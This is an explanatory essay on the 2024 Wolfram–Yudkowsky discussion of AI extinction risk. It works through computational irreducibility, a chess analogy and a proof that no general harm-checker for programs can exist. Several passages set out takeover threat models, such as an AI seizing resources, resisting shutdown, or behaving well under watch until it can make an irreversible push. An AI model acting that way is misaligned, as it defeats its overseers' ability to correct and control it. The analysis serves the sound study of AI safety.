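# Wolfram and Yudkowsky on AI risk: the November 2024 exchange over computational irreducibility and machine wanting

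## The November 2024 exchange and its two speakers

On 11 November 2024, the podcast Machine Learning Street Talk released a conversation of 4 hours 18 minutes between Stephen Wolfram, a physicist and software entrepreneur, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has written about the dangers of artificial intelligence since the early 2000s. They discussed whether advanced AI will kill everyone. Yudkowsky expects that it will if companies keep building it as they do now. Wolfram had doubts, many of them about what it means for a machine to want something and how far anyone can predict or control a powerful computing system.

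Machine Learning Street Talk presented its podcast episode *Eliezer Yudkowsky and Stephen Wolfram on AI X-risk* (2024) as a discussion. The episode description says the two men "discuss" AI and its existential risks, and mentions no moderator or motion. (An existential risk, or X-risk, is a risk of human extinction or of an equally permanent loss of humanity's prospects.) Some listeners took the episode for a debate anyway. In the comments on *AI 90 the wall*, a roundup of AI news on the web forum LessWrong, one person complained that Wolfram had not read up on Yudkowsky's work, then asked whether this was really a debate, since debates and interviews have different goals. The other person in the argument admitted to having used the word loosely. "Discussion" seems the fairer label. *Yudkowsky + Wolfram on AI Risk* (2024), a blog post from the following day, notes that the show also released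 a transcript.

### The machines in question

Most of the argument is about neural networks, which are very large formulas made of simple units. Each unit multiplies each number it receives by an adjustable weight, adds up the results, applies a simple function to the total, and passes the output to the next units. Wolfram (2023), in *Will AIs Take All Our Jobs and End Human History—or Not?*, describes the network inside ChatGPT as millions of such units with billions of connections. He notes that before training, the network would still turn text into text, but the output would not mean anything to us.

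Training is what sets the weights. Developers choose a measure of error, the loss L, which depends on all the weights w at once. A program then computes, for every weight, whether a slight increase would raise or lower the loss, and shifts all the weights a small step in the direction that lowers it:

w ← w − η∇L(w)

Here ∇L(w) is the list of slopes, one per weight, and η sets the size of the step. This is gradient descent, and developers repeat the step many times over many examples. Nobody writes down what the network should do internally, and working that out from the finished weights is hard. *Thoughts after the Wolfram and Yudkowsky discussion*, a LessWrong post by a listener, compares the process to "random walks through the space of linear algebra" that go on until something does what we want. The steps go downhill rather than at random, but the post is right that developers can test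 what comes out without understanding how the network produces it.

A large language model is a neural network trained to predict the next word, or piece of a word, in an enormous body of human text. On its own, it only continues whatever text it gets. An agent is a system that chooses actions to bring something about, taking their results into account. Developers can turn a language model into an agent by running it in a loop, where its output triggers actions, such as running code, and the results return to it as new text.

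Alignment means making an AI system pursue what its makers or users intend. In his essay, Wolfram uses the word a little differently, for the process of tweaking a network until its behaviour matches human examples. The difference matters here because a network can match every example its developers have and still do something nobody intended in a situation the examples didn't cover.

### Wolfram before the conversation

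Wolfram began his career in particle physics and earned his doctorate at 20. He founded and still runs the software company Wolfram Research. Walker, in *Stephen Wolfram — Constructing the Computational Paradigm*, introduces him as the creator of Mathematica, a program for doing mathematics, and Wolfram Alpha, which answers factual questions typed in ordinary language. In March 2023 he announced a plugin that let ChatGPT hand calculations to his company's software, arguing that a language model could not be expected to do nontrivial computations by itself (Wolfram 2023, *Posts from 2023*).

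Wolfram's work most relevant to the exchange began in the early 1980s, when he started running very small programs to see what they would do and found that some of the simplest rules produce great complexity. This led to two ideas, which he set out at length in his book *A New Kind of Science*. The first is computational irreducibility, which means that for some processes, no method can find the outcome much faster than running the process step by step. The second is his Principle of Computational Equivalence, the claim that almost all processes that are not obviously simple, including brains and many systems in nature, are equally sophisticated as computations.

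In the 2023 essay, Wolfram applied both ideas to the problem of building an AI that will "never do anything bad". He argues that even if people could agree on what counts as bad, they could not work out all the consequences of whatever rules they wrote down, or tell in advance whether a given set of training examples would produce a system capable of some particular mistake. The only way to rule out surprises is to keep the system simple enough to predict, which prevents it from using the full power of computation. He adds that nobody can prove a human leader won't do anything crazy either, though people take some comfort from knowing that the leader will suffer the consequences along with everyone else.

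In the same essay, however, Wolfram says that ChatGPT's computation is in practice almost entirely "shallow", because data passes through the network once for each piece of output and does not circulate freely inside it. Computation that shallow can't be irreducible, so his warnings about unpredictability are mainly about later systems that make fuller use of what computers can do.

Wolfram expected those later systems to be something like weather. A "civilization of AIs" would run alongside ours, mostly beyond our understanding, with the occasional AI equivalent of a hurricane or an ice age, and people would have to arrange their lives so that such events did not fundamentally matter. In his account, goals come from people. A machine can work towards a goal once it has one, but its raw computation does not supply anything we would recognise as a meaningful goal.

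Under the heading "So Will It End Badly?" Wolfram discussed human extinction. He wrote that nature could wipe us out too but probably won't, because it seems to be in enough of an equilibrium, whereas AIs are new and may be different. He then argued against the idea of an "apex intelligence" that improves itself until it dominates everything. He reasoned that some possible program exceeds any achievement you name. For example, however long a run time you choose, some Turing machine (an idealised computer) runs longer and still halts. He concluded that no system can be best at everything, and that in the long run there will be an ecosystem of AIs without a single winner.

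This does not prove enough, because a system can be better than people at the things they need to survive without being the best possible at every task, and an ecosystem with no single winner can still have losers. Wolfram conceded part of this, writing that the ecosystem might arrive only eventually and that in the meantime the tendency to centralise AI "has a certain danger". He also worried that AIs trained on human behaviour might pick up a competitive "drive to win", and hoped that an agreed set of principles, an "AI constitution", could override it. His publishing house reissued the essay as an ebook in summer 2026, and *Will AIs Take All Our Jobs and End Human History—or Not?* (Wolfram, 2026) kept that section in its contents.

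### Yudkowsky before the conversation

Yudkowsky co-founded what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in 2000, as the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence. The *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute* lists an essay called "Creating Friendly AI" among the institute's early output, along with a project for a new programming language meant to help bring about superhuman AI. Between 2006 and 2009 he wrote the Sequences, a long series of essays on reasoning and AI that drew a community of readers around LessWrong. The institute took its present name after a conference in 2012.

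Long before he met Wolfram, Yudkowsky had concluded that people should not build such systems at all. In spring 2023, within weeks of Wolfram's essay, he published an article in *Time* magazine calling for a moratorium on further AI training runs. He spent much of that year giving interviews, and MIRI's list of them ranges from the economics podcast EconTalk to Fox News. In 2024 MIRI shifted from technical alignment research towards communications and policy, so a four-hour podcast with a famous scientist suited its new focus.

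MIRI's February 2025 newsletter described the conversation as one about AI risk but noted that Yudkowsky objects to the phrase, because nobody would talk about "asteroid risk" if an asteroid were heading directly for our planet. The word "risk" suggests a hazard that will probably pass us by, and Yudkowsky thinks the present course ends in catastrophe unless somebody changes it. The comparison assumes the point in dispute, however, since astronomers can compute an asteroid's path and Wolfram wanted to know whether anyone can do something similar for AI.

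### Yudkowsky's argument in five steps

The argument can be divided in many ways. In April 2023, Rob Bensinger, a colleague of Yudkowsky's at MIRI, gave ten basic reasons for expecting ruin. Five steps are enough to show where Yudkowsky and Wolfram disagree. The numbering is a reconstruction from listeners' accounts and the show's description.

1. Companies will keep building more capable AI until some system is better than people at bringing about outcomes in the world, including when people are trying to stop it.
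2. A system that capable will want things in the behavioural sense. It will reliably steer towards some outcome and find a new route when something blocks the first one, whatever it does or does not feel.
3. The outcome it steers towards will not be the one its makers intended. Training shapes behaviour on the training examples, and nobody knows how to specify the goals of the resulting system or how to check them.
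4. Almost any unintended goal is deadly to people when a system that capable pursues it. Resources and survival are useful for nearly every goal, people are using the resources, and people might switch the system off or build a rival to it.
5. Everyone therefore dies. That is terrible by our own standards, whatever the system achieves afterwards, so nobody should build it until the problem in step 3 has a solution.

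The argument depends on both steps 3 and 4. If step 3 holds and step 4 fails, there will be many AI systems with odd goals, which might be a nuisance or merely strange. If step 4 holds, getting the goals roughly right may not be good enough.

Even sympathetic listeners disagree about where the danger mainly comes from. *Thoughts after the Wolfram and Yudkowsky discussion* accepts that something smart that wants something a lot will tend to get it, even if killing people is a consequence, but attributes the danger mainly to human error, because people are bad at building things to specification. The writer suspects that Yudkowsky considers the problem harder than that, but doesn't know why. A commenter replied that Yudkowsky would probably not be pessimistic about an AI whose workings its builders deeply understood. On that reading, the problem is that today's methods produce capable systems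 that their builders don't deeply understand.

Wolfram already grants a good part of this in his 2023 essay. He agrees that nobody can guarantee how an advanced AI will behave, which is close to half of step 3. He disagrees with Yudkowsky about step 2, because he thinks goals come from people, and about step 4, because he expects coexistence. His worry about an inherited "drive to win" also points towards conflict, but Yudkowsky's step 4 doesn't depend on inherited competitiveness. It only requires the machine to have a goal that people are in the way of.

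### The four hours in order

Machine Learning Street Talk published a chapter list with the episode. The titles give only each passage's subject, but they show how long the two men took to reach the central question.

The first 81 minutes are largely about value and truth. Computational irreducibility comes up within seven minutes, and a chapter on existential risk and "species succession" starts at 20 minutes and lasts a little over three minutes. The speakers then discuss consciousness, the moral value of human minds compared with computation, and whether a copy of a brain would be the same person. From about 55 minutes, they discuss persuasion, mathematical truth and quantum mechanics.

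The next hour and a half of the discussion covers wanting and prediction. It opens with how an AI might perceive physical laws and what limits computation puts on it. At 1:35 the two speakers turn to AI motivation and the charge of anthropomorphism, which means describing machines as if they were people. The longest chapter in this part, at over 21 minutes, is about whether to explain an AI's behaviour by its purposes or by its mechanism. Two chapters of about 20 minutes each follow, one on machine learning as an assembly of computational components and one on safety and predictability in complex systems.

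The first part devoted to goals starts at 2:50, about two-thirds of the way through. It begins with the difficulty of specifying a goal and reaches goals and human extinction at 3:02. At 3:20 the speakers turn to inner optimisers, which are trained systems that themselves search for ways to reach a goal, possibly a different one from the goal their makers trained them on. A 22-minute chapter on changing AI goals and extinction starts at 3:34, followed by comparisons with biology. Near the end, the speakers discuss expert estimates of the danger for three and a half minutes, and in the last five minutes they discuss economics and the spread of the technology.

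## Rule 30: what computational irreducibility claims

Much of Wolfram's argument about AI depends on computational irreducibility, which is easiest to understand in a system that anyone can run with pencil and paper.

A cellular automaton is a row or grid of cells that all change colour together, step by step, under one fixed rule. In the simplest kind, the elementary cellular automata, every cell is black (1) or white (0), and its next colour depends only on its present colour and the colours of its left and right neighbours. Three cells have eight possible colourings, so a rule is just a list of eight answers, and there are 2⁸ = 256 possible rules. Wolfram numbers each rule by reading its answers as a binary number. For rule 30 they spell 00011110, which is 30:

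| Left, centre, right | 111 | 110 | 101 | 100 | 011 | 010 | 001 | 000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New cell | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The same rule fits in one line:

new cell = left XOR (centre OR right)

OR gives 1 if at least one of its two inputs is 1, and XOR gives 1 if exactly one of them is.

Start with one black cell in an endless white row. At step 1, the starting cell has the colouring 010 around it and stays black. Its left neighbour has 001 and its right neighbour has 100, so both turn black, and the row is 111. At step 2 the middle cell has 111 around it and turns white. The other cells follow in the same way:

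```
step 0            1
step 1          1 1 1
step 2        1 1 0 0 1
step 3      1 1 0 1 1 1 1
step 4    1 1 0 0 1 0 0 0 1
step 5  1 1 0 1 1 1 1 0 1 1 1
```

Wolfram at first expected a rule this simple to produce a simple pattern. Stripes form on the left (Wolfram, 2019, *Announcing the Rule 30 Prizes*), but much of the rest looks random, including the column straight below the starting cell, which begins 1, 1, 0, 1, 1, 1.

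### Rule 90 and its shortcut

Rule 90's formula is almost the same as Rule 30's: new cell = left XOR right. Starting from one black cell, its first rows are 1, 101, 10001 and 1010101. For Rule 90, there is a way to calculate a later row without calculating every row before it.

Under rule 90, each black cell in effect sends one copy of itself to the left and one to the right, and two copies that land on the same cell cancel. The colour of a cell after t steps therefore depends only on whether the number of paths leading to it from the starting cell is odd or even. A path with k moves to the right and t − k to the left ends at position 2k − t, and the number of such paths is the binomial coefficient C(t, k), the number of ways to choose k things out of t. So

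cell at step t, position 2k − t = C(t, k) modulo 2

and every other cell in the row is white. C(t, k) is odd exactly when t has a 1 everywhere that k has a 1 in binary. In binary, 1,024 is a 1 followed by ten zeros, so only k = 0 and k = 1,024 pass the test. At step 1,024 the two outermost cells are black and the 2,047 cells between them are white. Running the rule that far takes about a million cell updates, and the formula takes a glance at eleven binary digits.

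Nobody knows a trick like this for rule 30. If the three cells are p, q and r, rule 30 is p + q + r + qr modulo 2. Without the product qr it would be rule 150, for which, Wolfram notes, ordinary algebra gives a complete theory. The product prevents path-counting because the effect of one black cell now depends on its neighbors, so you can no longer follow each contribution separately. *Finite Configurations Cannot Generate a Constant Trace in Rule 30* (Condrey, 2026) gives a small example that starts with two black cells separated by one white cell. Under rule 90 the middle cell stays white forever, because whatever arrives from the left cancels whatever arrives from the right, but under rule 30 it turns black at step 3.

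### The claim and a formal version of it

Wolfram's *Undecidability and Intractability in Theoretical Physics* (1985) starts from the idea that physical theories describe processes as computations, and computers are themselves physical systems. You can always find out what a system will do by simulating every step. Physicists have often found formulas that give the answer directly, as for two bodies orbiting each other. Wolfram conjectured that most systems have no such shortcut. A shortcut needs a computation more sophisticated than the system's own, and none exists if the system can already do anything a computer can.

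In *A New Kind of Science* (2002), Wolfram calls irreducibility "a very general phenomenon" and suspects that it applies to human trains of thought too. He thinks they follow definite rules but seem free of obvious laws because nobody can work out where they lead without going through them.

*Explaining Emergence* (2023) describes irreducibility in everyday terms as the lack of a formula that gives step n directly. This is hard to turn into a definition. Suppose the definition required any program that reaches step n to go through every earlier row exactly. A program could run rule 30 with black and white swapped throughout, then swap the colours back at the end. It need never write down an earlier row of rule 30, so rule 30 would not count as irreducible, even though the program saves no work.

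Zwirn and Delahaye (2011), in *Unpredictability and Computational Irreducibility*, proposed a definition that survives this trick. Let Eₙ be the row at step n. Their definition uses two kinds of program:

- A simulator computes Eₙ for any n it receives and writes out all the earlier rows in order on the way. T(n) is the time the most efficient simulator needs.
- An approximation of a simulator also writes out a series of intermediate results, one per step, but they only have to be close to the rows. Close means that one fixed helper program can turn the i-th result into Eᵢ in F(i) steps, where F(n) is negligible beside T(n)/n, the average time a simulator spends per row.

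An automaton is computationally irreducible if every program that computes its state Eₙ for all n is an approximation of a simulator. Any such program goes through something very close to the automaton's actual history.

They then prove that no program can be faster than an irreducible automaton by more than a constant factor. By the definition, any program M that computes every Eₙ writes out near-copies of the rows as it goes. With the helper program added, M also writes out each true row. This adds n conversions, each taking negligible time compared with T(n)/n, so the total extra time is negligible compared with T(n). The modified M is therefore a simulator that takes almost the same time as the original. By assumption no simulator beats T(n), so the original M was not much faster than T(n) either.

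The phrase "for all n" matters because for any single step there is a fast program that stores the answer and prints it. Irreducibility is about how the running time of general methods changes as n grows.

Even with a good definition of irreducibility, Zwirn and Delahaye say that proving any explicit example irreducible is an open problem. They list rule 30, rule 110, the n-th prime number and the powers of 2 written in base 10 as candidates. The powers of 2 look doubtful, because repeated squaring, which Wolfram explains for powers of 3, reaches 2ⁿ in only about log n multiplications without computing all the smaller powers. With a fast multiplication algorithm, this is quicker than listing them.

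*Computational Irreducibility and Computational Analogy* (2013) cites work by Reisinger and colleagues suggesting that irreducibility depends on how you represent the problem, so it may not be wholly a property of the process.

### Proofs and conjectures

The proofs in this area concern what a system can do across all its possible starting rows. Matthew Cook proved that rule 110, another of the 256, is universal, meaning that with the right starting row it can carry out any computation that any computer can. Small structures travel through the rule 110 pattern, and Cook arranged them so that their collisions perform the computation. Noronha (2026), in *A repeating sequence of simple rules creates a universal computer*, uses even simpler ingredients, reproducing rule 110 by alternating three trivial rules from cell to cell.

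Alan Turing showed that no program can determine, for every program, whether it will ever halt, so some questions about a universal system's unlimited future have no general method of solution. Some problems also provably need more time than others, and Zwirn and Delahaye use this to show that nobody can significantly speed up a universal Turing machine. Doing so would speed up every program it runs, including those that provably have no faster version.

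Wolfram is clear that universality means only that suitable starting rows exist. It implies nothing about what happens from a particular row or how long a given result will take. This probably explains why the literature seems to disagree about rule 110. Israeli and Goldenfeld, in *On computational irreducibility and the predictability of complex physical systems*, call it irreducible because it is universal, while Zwirn and Delahaye, who start from a single black cell, list it only as a candidate.

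Rule 30 is in a weaker position, since nobody has proved even that it is universal. In 2019 Wolfram offered $30,000 for answers to three questions about the centre column that grows from one black cell:

1. Does the column never settle into a repeating pattern?
2. Do black and white each make up half of it in the long run?
3. Does finding the n-th cell take an effort that grows at least in proportion to n?

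Wolfram suspects the answer to all three questions is yes. The first billion cells include 500,025,038 black ones and never start to repeat. An amateur research project's page, Wolfram · Collatz · Mahler's *Rule 30*, listed all three questions as open in October 2026, and two technical papers from September 2026 agree on the questions they address.

Researchers have partial results on the first question. Erica Jen showed in 1986 that no two columns can both become periodic. Condrey identifies every starting row that holds the centre at one colour forever. All of these rows except the blank one have infinitely many black cells, so no column that grows from a finite pattern can end up all black or all white. No one yet knows whether such a column could end up alternating between black and white.

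*Diagonal Periods and Newton Supports of Rules 30, 86 and 135* (2026) considers a possible shortcut for finding the n-th cell of rule 30's centre column, using a machine with a fixed number of internal states that reads the binary digits of n, starting from the last. Some complicated-looking sequences need very few states. The Thue–Morse sequence, which is 1 when n has an odd number of 1s in binary, needs two. The centre column of rule 30 would need at least 8,191. This result does not rule out larger machines of this type or other methods.

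The third question is the one about irreducibility, but a proof of "yes" would not establish the full claim. Running rule 30 directly for n steps takes about n² cell updates. A method that needed only n^1.5 would be much faster, and the answer could still be "yes". Wolfram admits that his threshold is somewhat arbitrary and says he knows of no method that lowers the exponent below 2.

The evidence that rule 30 is irreducible is that people have looked for shortcuts and failed. Wolfram tried statistical tests and neural networks and found none. These failures are some evidence, but his essay also gives a reason for caution. Until the 1990s mathematicians assumed that nobody could compute the n-th digit of π without computing all the digits before it. In 1995 Simon Plouffe found a way to do it in binary. The work still grows at least in proportion to n, but the method doesn't require the earlier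 digits.

### The Principle of Computational Equivalence

Wolfram expects irreducibility almost everywhere because of his Principle of Computational Equivalence, under which almost all processes that are not obviously simple are equally sophisticated as computations. If the principle holds, a person or machine trying to predict a complicated process is usually no more sophisticated than the process and has no general advantage over it. Wolfram discusses irreducibility in the 2002 book's chapter on the principle, in a section titled *Computational Irreducibility*.

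The principle predicts that rule 30 is universal. It also led Wolfram to suspect that a particular Turing machine with two states and three colours was universal, and in 2007 he offered a prize for a proof either way. Someone proved him right in about four months, which he counts as strong evidence for the principle.

The principle calls for caution, partly because "obviously simple" has no exact meaning, so it is hard to say what would refute it. If a complicated-looking rule turned out to have a shortcut, a defender could reply that it had been simple all along. The confirmed cases are also a small and biased sample. The known proofs of universality work by finding separate structures in a pattern and building with them, as Wolfram notes, and rule 30 has no obvious structures of that sort. Success with systems that have usable structures does little to show that the others are universal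 too.

Mathematics also allows systems that are neither simple nor universal. In the 1950s Richard Friedberg and Albert Muchnik independently proved that some problems are unsolvable by any program but strictly easier than the halting problem. The known examples are artificial, so they don't refute a claim about "almost all" processes, but they mean the principle needs evidence of its own.

For prediction, the most serious gap is that two universal systems can be equally sophisticated while one is much faster at a given task. Zwirn and Delahaye give the example of checking whether a string of l letters reads the same backwards. A Turing machine with one tape needs about l² steps and one with two tapes needs about l, but the principle treats the two machines as equally sophisticated.

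### Pockets of reducibility

Even if rule 30 is irreducible, it has pockets of reducibility, which are aspects of the process that can still be predicted with a shortcut. For example, from step 2 onwards, the fourth cell from the left end of each row alternates 0, 1, 0, 1 forever. Cells at the same distance from the left end form a diagonal, and each diagonal's next value depends only on its own current value and those of the two diagonals further out. By step 2 the second and third diagonals have settled at 1 and 0, which makes the fourth flip at every step. Its cell at step one million will therefore be 0, or white.

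The diagonals on the right also repeat, but their periods grow quickly. According to the amateur project's figures, the 54th diagonal from the right edge repeats only every 4,194,304 rows. The centre column moves one diagonal further in at each step, so the repetition along any one diagonal doesn't help predict it.

Other pockets take work to find. Researchers at Google DeepMind and the University of Cambridge used a system built on the language model Gemini to study 11 small Turing machines, the Russian technology site ixbt.com reported in *ИИ Google DeepMind самостоятельно вывел и доказал математические закономерности для 11 машин* (2026). For each machine, the system found a rule that covers many steps at once and proved it in Lean 4, a program that checks proofs mechanically. Even with these rules, no one knows whether any of the 11 machines ever halts.

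Israeli and Goldenfeld searched for pockets systematically. They pointed out that physicists rarely want every detail of a system and usually settle for a blurred, large-scale description, so they asked whether the blurred version of an automaton follows a rule of its own. Their method is called coarse-graining:

1. Divide the row into blocks of N cells. Run the original rule for N steps on every possible group of three neighbouring blocks, which gives the next state of the middle block.
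2. Choose a way to blur, meaning a map P that gives some different blocks the same label. This step throws information away.
3. Check that the blurred rule is consistent. If two groups of three blocks have the same labels now, their middle blocks must have the same label N steps later. If this ever fails, try another N or another P.

When the check succeeds, blurring the starting row and then running the new rule gives exactly the same outcome as running the original rule and then blurring the result.

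One of their examples is rule 146, whose pattern looks random. They take blocks of three cells and label a block black only if all three cells are black. The blurred system follows rule 128, under which a cell is black only if it and both its neighbours were black, so black regions shrink until they disappear. This follows from rule 146, which makes a cell black when the three cells above it are 111, 100 or 001. For three neighbouring cells to turn black together, every group of three neighbours among the five cells above them must match one of those patterns, and only 11111 meets that condition. Any solid black run of three or more cells therefore loses a cell from each end at every step, and no new ones form. A run of 101 cells shrinks to 99 after one step and 97 after two, regardless of the pattern around it.

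Israeli and Goldenfeld coarse-grained 240 of the 256 rules. This is less damaging to Wolfram than it sounds, because many of the 240 are simple to start with and a coarse-grained rule can be as complicated as the original. The only elementary rule they regarded as proven irreducible was rule 110, and the easily predictable version they found for it is trivial. Rule 110 never produces the sequence 01010, so if the coarse-grained version records only whether each block is 01010, the answer after the start is always no. For a less trivial case they had to combine two rules artificially, giving each cell a letter that follows rule 110 and a digit that follows rule 128. Anyone who cares only about the digits can ignore the letters, which are as hard to predict as ever.

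Rule 30 was one of the 16 rules that Israeli and Goldenfeld could not coarse-grain, along with rules 45 and 106 and the mirrored or colour-swapped versions of all three. They did not know whether the cause was limited computing power or something deeper. The other four, rule 154 and its variants, behave simply, so failing to find a coarse-graining is not a sign of irreducibility either.

Their explanation of why blurring can help is more useful than the count. Sometimes the discarded details had no effect, and the blurred system is as complicated as the original. In other cases the details matter, and the effect of changing one cell may spread without limit. But if all the resulting histories look the same after blurring, the large-scale description stays predictable even though the small-scale one does not. Their longer paper, *Coarse-graining of cellular automata, emergence, and the predictability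 of complex systems*, concludes that irreducibility is a poor measure of physical complexity, because the quantities that matter to a physicist may be simple even when the microscopic behaviour isn't.

### What irreducibility does not rule out

If a process is computationally irreducible, no other method gains an ever-larger advantage over running its steps as you look further ahead. You can still know an outcome in advance by running the same steps on a faster computer.

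It also allows exact statistical prediction. If rule 30 starts from a random row in which every cell is a fair coin toss, each cell at every later step has a probability of exactly one half of being black. *Symmetric Nonlinear Cellular Automata as Algebraic References for Rule 30* (2026) states this as a theorem. Its proof wrongly assumes that a fair bit XORed with any other bit is fair, even if the two are related, but a bit XORed with itself is always 0. The theorem is still true, because a cell's colour after t steps is that of the starting cell t places to its left, XORed with a value that depends only on starting cells further right. That starting cell is a fair toss independent of all the others, so the result is fair too. The theorem doesn't cover Wolfram's prize questions, which start from a single black cell and involve no randomness.

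Approximate predictions are also possible. Wolfram measured the boundary between the stripes on the left of rule 30 and the disorder beside them. Over about 100,000 steps, it moved left by an average of 0.252 cells per step, with roughly random fluctuations. Nobody has proved that this rate will continue, but one could use it to make a good guess at where the stripes end at step 200,000.

Finally, people can prove that certain things will never happen in a system they cannot predict in detail. The centre column of rule 30 will never settle on a single colour, and rule 110 will never produce the pattern 01010. Both results hold for every future step, and nobody had to simulate those steps to prove them. But each proof relies on particular features of its rule. There is no general method for finding such a proof for an arbitrary question, and for some questions about universal systems, Turing's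 theorem means that no such method can exist.

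## A chess engine: predicting and controlling a system whose moves cannot be foreseen

The best chess engines beat every human player, and no human can predict their moves. Long before he met Wolfram, Yudkowsky used chess to argue that you can predict the outcome of a contest without predicting the steps that lead to it. If he was right, irreducibility matters less to the danger from AI than Wolfram's emphasis on it suggests.

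### Two uses of irreducibility

Four chapters in Machine Learning Street Talk's published chapter list, totaling about 44 minutes, deal with irreducibility, predictability or the limits of computation. *Yudkowsky + Wolfram on AI Risk* reports that Wolfram also made remarks about irreducibility throughout the rest of the conversation, that he has long been used to facing computers smarter than he is, and that he regards the universe as smarter than he is too. A commenter on *Thoughts after the Wolfram and Yudkowsky discussion* complained that Wolfram kept going back to irreducibility when Yudkowsky's argument probably didn't depend on it. Checking whether it did takes some work, because Wolfram uses irreducibility to make two quite different claims.

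One of Wolfram's claims is that people cannot foresee what an AI will do. He argued in his 2023 essay that nobody can rule out bad surprises from an AI without limiting how much of its computing power it uses, and he repeated the argument on stage that year in All-In Summit's *Stephen Wolfram on computation, AI, and the nature of the universe*.

The other claim is that an AI cannot foresee what the world will do. In *Can AI Solve Science?*, Wolfram describes irreducibility as a "hard limit" on what AI can do for science. If a physical process has no shortcut, an AI has to simulate it step by step or observe it, just as people do. An AI that tried to take over the world would run into the same limit, since its plan would depend on markets, weather and the decisions of several billion people.

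The first claim sounds like a reason to worry and the second like a reason to relax. Yudkowsky's chess argument bears on both.

### Predicting the winner

Yudkowsky set out the argument in two essays from October 2008, *Expected Creative Surprises* and *Belief in Intelligence*. He starts by granting what looks like Wolfram's point, that you cannot predict all of a better player's moves. If you could predict exactly where the player would move in every position, you could make those moves yourself and play at least as well.

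A weak player would guess the same next move for Garry Kasparov as for an ordinary grandmaster, but can still believe that Kasparov is better. According to Yudkowsky, someone who believes this expects the game to end in a position in which Kasparov has won. That class of positions is enormous and vague, but plenty of positions lie outside it, so the belief can turn out to be false.

His second example has no opponent. A friend drives you to the airport through a city you don't know. At each junction you can't tell whether the car will turn left or right, and you may not know where in the city you started. You can still predict that you will end up at the airport if you know that your friend wants to get you there and drives well enough to do it.

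Chess players put numbers on this kind of prediction. The Elo system gives each player a rating based on past results. If one player's rating is d points higher than the other's, the stronger player's expected score per game is

E = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

where a win counts as 1, a draw as ½ and a loss as 0. With a gap of 400 points, 10^(−1) is 0.1, so E = 1/1.1, or about 0.91.

| Rating gap d | Expected score of the stronger player |
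|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 |
| 200 | 0.76 |
| 400 | 0.91 |
| 800 | 0.99 |

Over 100 games, a player with an 800-point rating advantage can expect to score about 99 points. You can work this out without knowing any of the moves, or even the rules of chess.

Yudkowsky distinguishes this unpredictability from that of a random number generator. Suppose you assign a probability to each move Kasparov might make in every position, and a second player picks moves at random with those probabilities. Your forecast of the next move is the same for both players, but you should bet on Kasparov over the random player, because when a strong player surprises you, the move is usually better than the one you expected.

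In the terms of the previous section, the winner of a chess game is a pocket of reducibility. Wolfram relies on such pockets himself. At the All-In Summit he described searching through simple programs until he found a good random number generator. If asked why it works, he said, he would have to say he doesn't know. He trusts a property of the output without predicting any particular bit. So he has no general reason to reject Yudkowsky's form of inference, though he could fairly ask for the same quality of evidence.

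### Where the world differs from a chessboard

An Elo forecast depends on a long record of games under the same rules. There is no such record of contests between humanity and a much more capable AI, so the figures 0.91 and 0.99 illustrate the reasoning but can't be used to estimate the odds. Elo ratings also come from games in which both sides start with the same pieces. If the engine started without its queen, its rating would no longer give its expected score. In a conflict with AI, people would start with control of the power stations, the factories and the armies. That advantage might help a lot or very little, depending on the size of the gap in ability.

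A bigger difference is that we know the chess engine's goal. The rules define winning, and one player's win is the other's loss. Whether the engine wants to win in any deeper sense doesn't affect the forecast. Yudkowsky's airport prediction likewise works only because you know where your friend is trying to go, and in that case the driver's success is also yours. If nobody knows an AI's goal, the same reasoning shows only that a capable enough AI will bring about something that ranks high by that goal. Getting from there to human extinction requires a separate premise, step 4 of Yudkowsky's argument. Chess can't support that premise, because its rules already set the players against each other.

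*Thoughts after the Wolfram and Yudkowsky discussion* addresses the outcome more directly, using a concession Wolfram made about physics. He argued that an AI might have a conception of physics that is valid but alien to us, and granted that to us it would still look as if it were following our physics. The piece argues that this concession makes the rest unimportant. We may misunderstand the AI's inner life and source code, but we can treat whatever is steering the world as a single system and ask whether we will like where the world ends up. This is the right question, but it leaves the same gap as the chess argument, because knowing that something steers well doesn't tell us where it is going.

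A chess engine has the complete rules and can see the whole board, so it can work out exactly what position any sequence of moves would lead to. Nobody has the complete rules for a war or an economy, and Wolfram's claim about the AI's own planning is strongest there. Suppose a plan has 50 steps and each has a 95 per cent chance of going as expected, independently of the others. The chance that they all do is 0.95⁵⁰, or about 8 per cent, so an AI that had to write out its whole plan in advance and get it right the first time would probably fail.

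But in most positions, a chess engine can't search to the end of the game either. It looks some way ahead, gives each position it reaches an approximate score, makes one move, and starts again after the opponent replies. The scores are imperfect shortcuts, but they only have to be better than the opponent's.

You can often control a process without predicting it. Suppose a cart on a long track gets one push per step from the centre column of rule 30, one metre to the right for a black cell and one metre to the left for a white one. Based on Wolfram's count of black cells, the cart would be 50,076 metres to the right after a billion steps, and nobody knows a fast way to calculate that. But if a controller checks the cart after every push and moves it back to the start, the cart never gets more than one metre away. This would work even if all of Wolfram's prize problems were unsolvable.

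Irreducibility is therefore weak protection against a capable AI. The AI could steer the world without foreseeing it if it could notice when things went off course and correct them faster than people could interfere. Wolfram is still partly right, because corrections take time and some mistakes leave no chance for correction. An AI that needed new knowledge of chemistry or biology might have to do experiments it couldn't speed up, and people might notice them.

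The cart also offers some hope that people could control an AI they can't predict, by watching it and correcting it. But rule 30 produces the same pushes whatever the controller does, while a capable AI with a goal of its own could take the controller into account. For instance, it could behave well until it was able to make a push too large to reverse.

### Checking an arbitrary program

The most ambitious form of control would be to foresee every action. You can do this with a chess engine by running a second copy on the same position, at least if the engine makes no random choices. With an AI acting in the world, you would also need to know every input it was going to receive. Nobody will have that knowledge, but most purposes don't require it.

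It would be enough to know that certain things will never happen. For a chess engine, one such guarantee is easy. A small program between the engine and the board can compare every move with the rules and reject illegal ones. If that program is correct, no illegal move reaches the board, however strong or hard to understand the engine is. It would be good to have a similar checker for harm that could determine, for any AI system, whether it will ever hurt people.

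No such checker can exist for all programs, as Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2016), in *Superintelligence cannot be contained*, argue with a proof based on Turing's. (A journal published the paper in 2021.) They generously assume that somebody has already written down a precise and reliable account of what people need protection from. They then imagine a function Harm(R, D), which takes a program R and its input D, always finishes, and correctly reports whether running R on D will harm humans. The proof goes like this:

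1. Take any program T and any input I.
2. Write a new program that first runs T on I in isolation, where it can't hurt anyone, and then does something harmful if T ever finishes.
3. Give the new program to the checker. It causes harm exactly when T halts on I.
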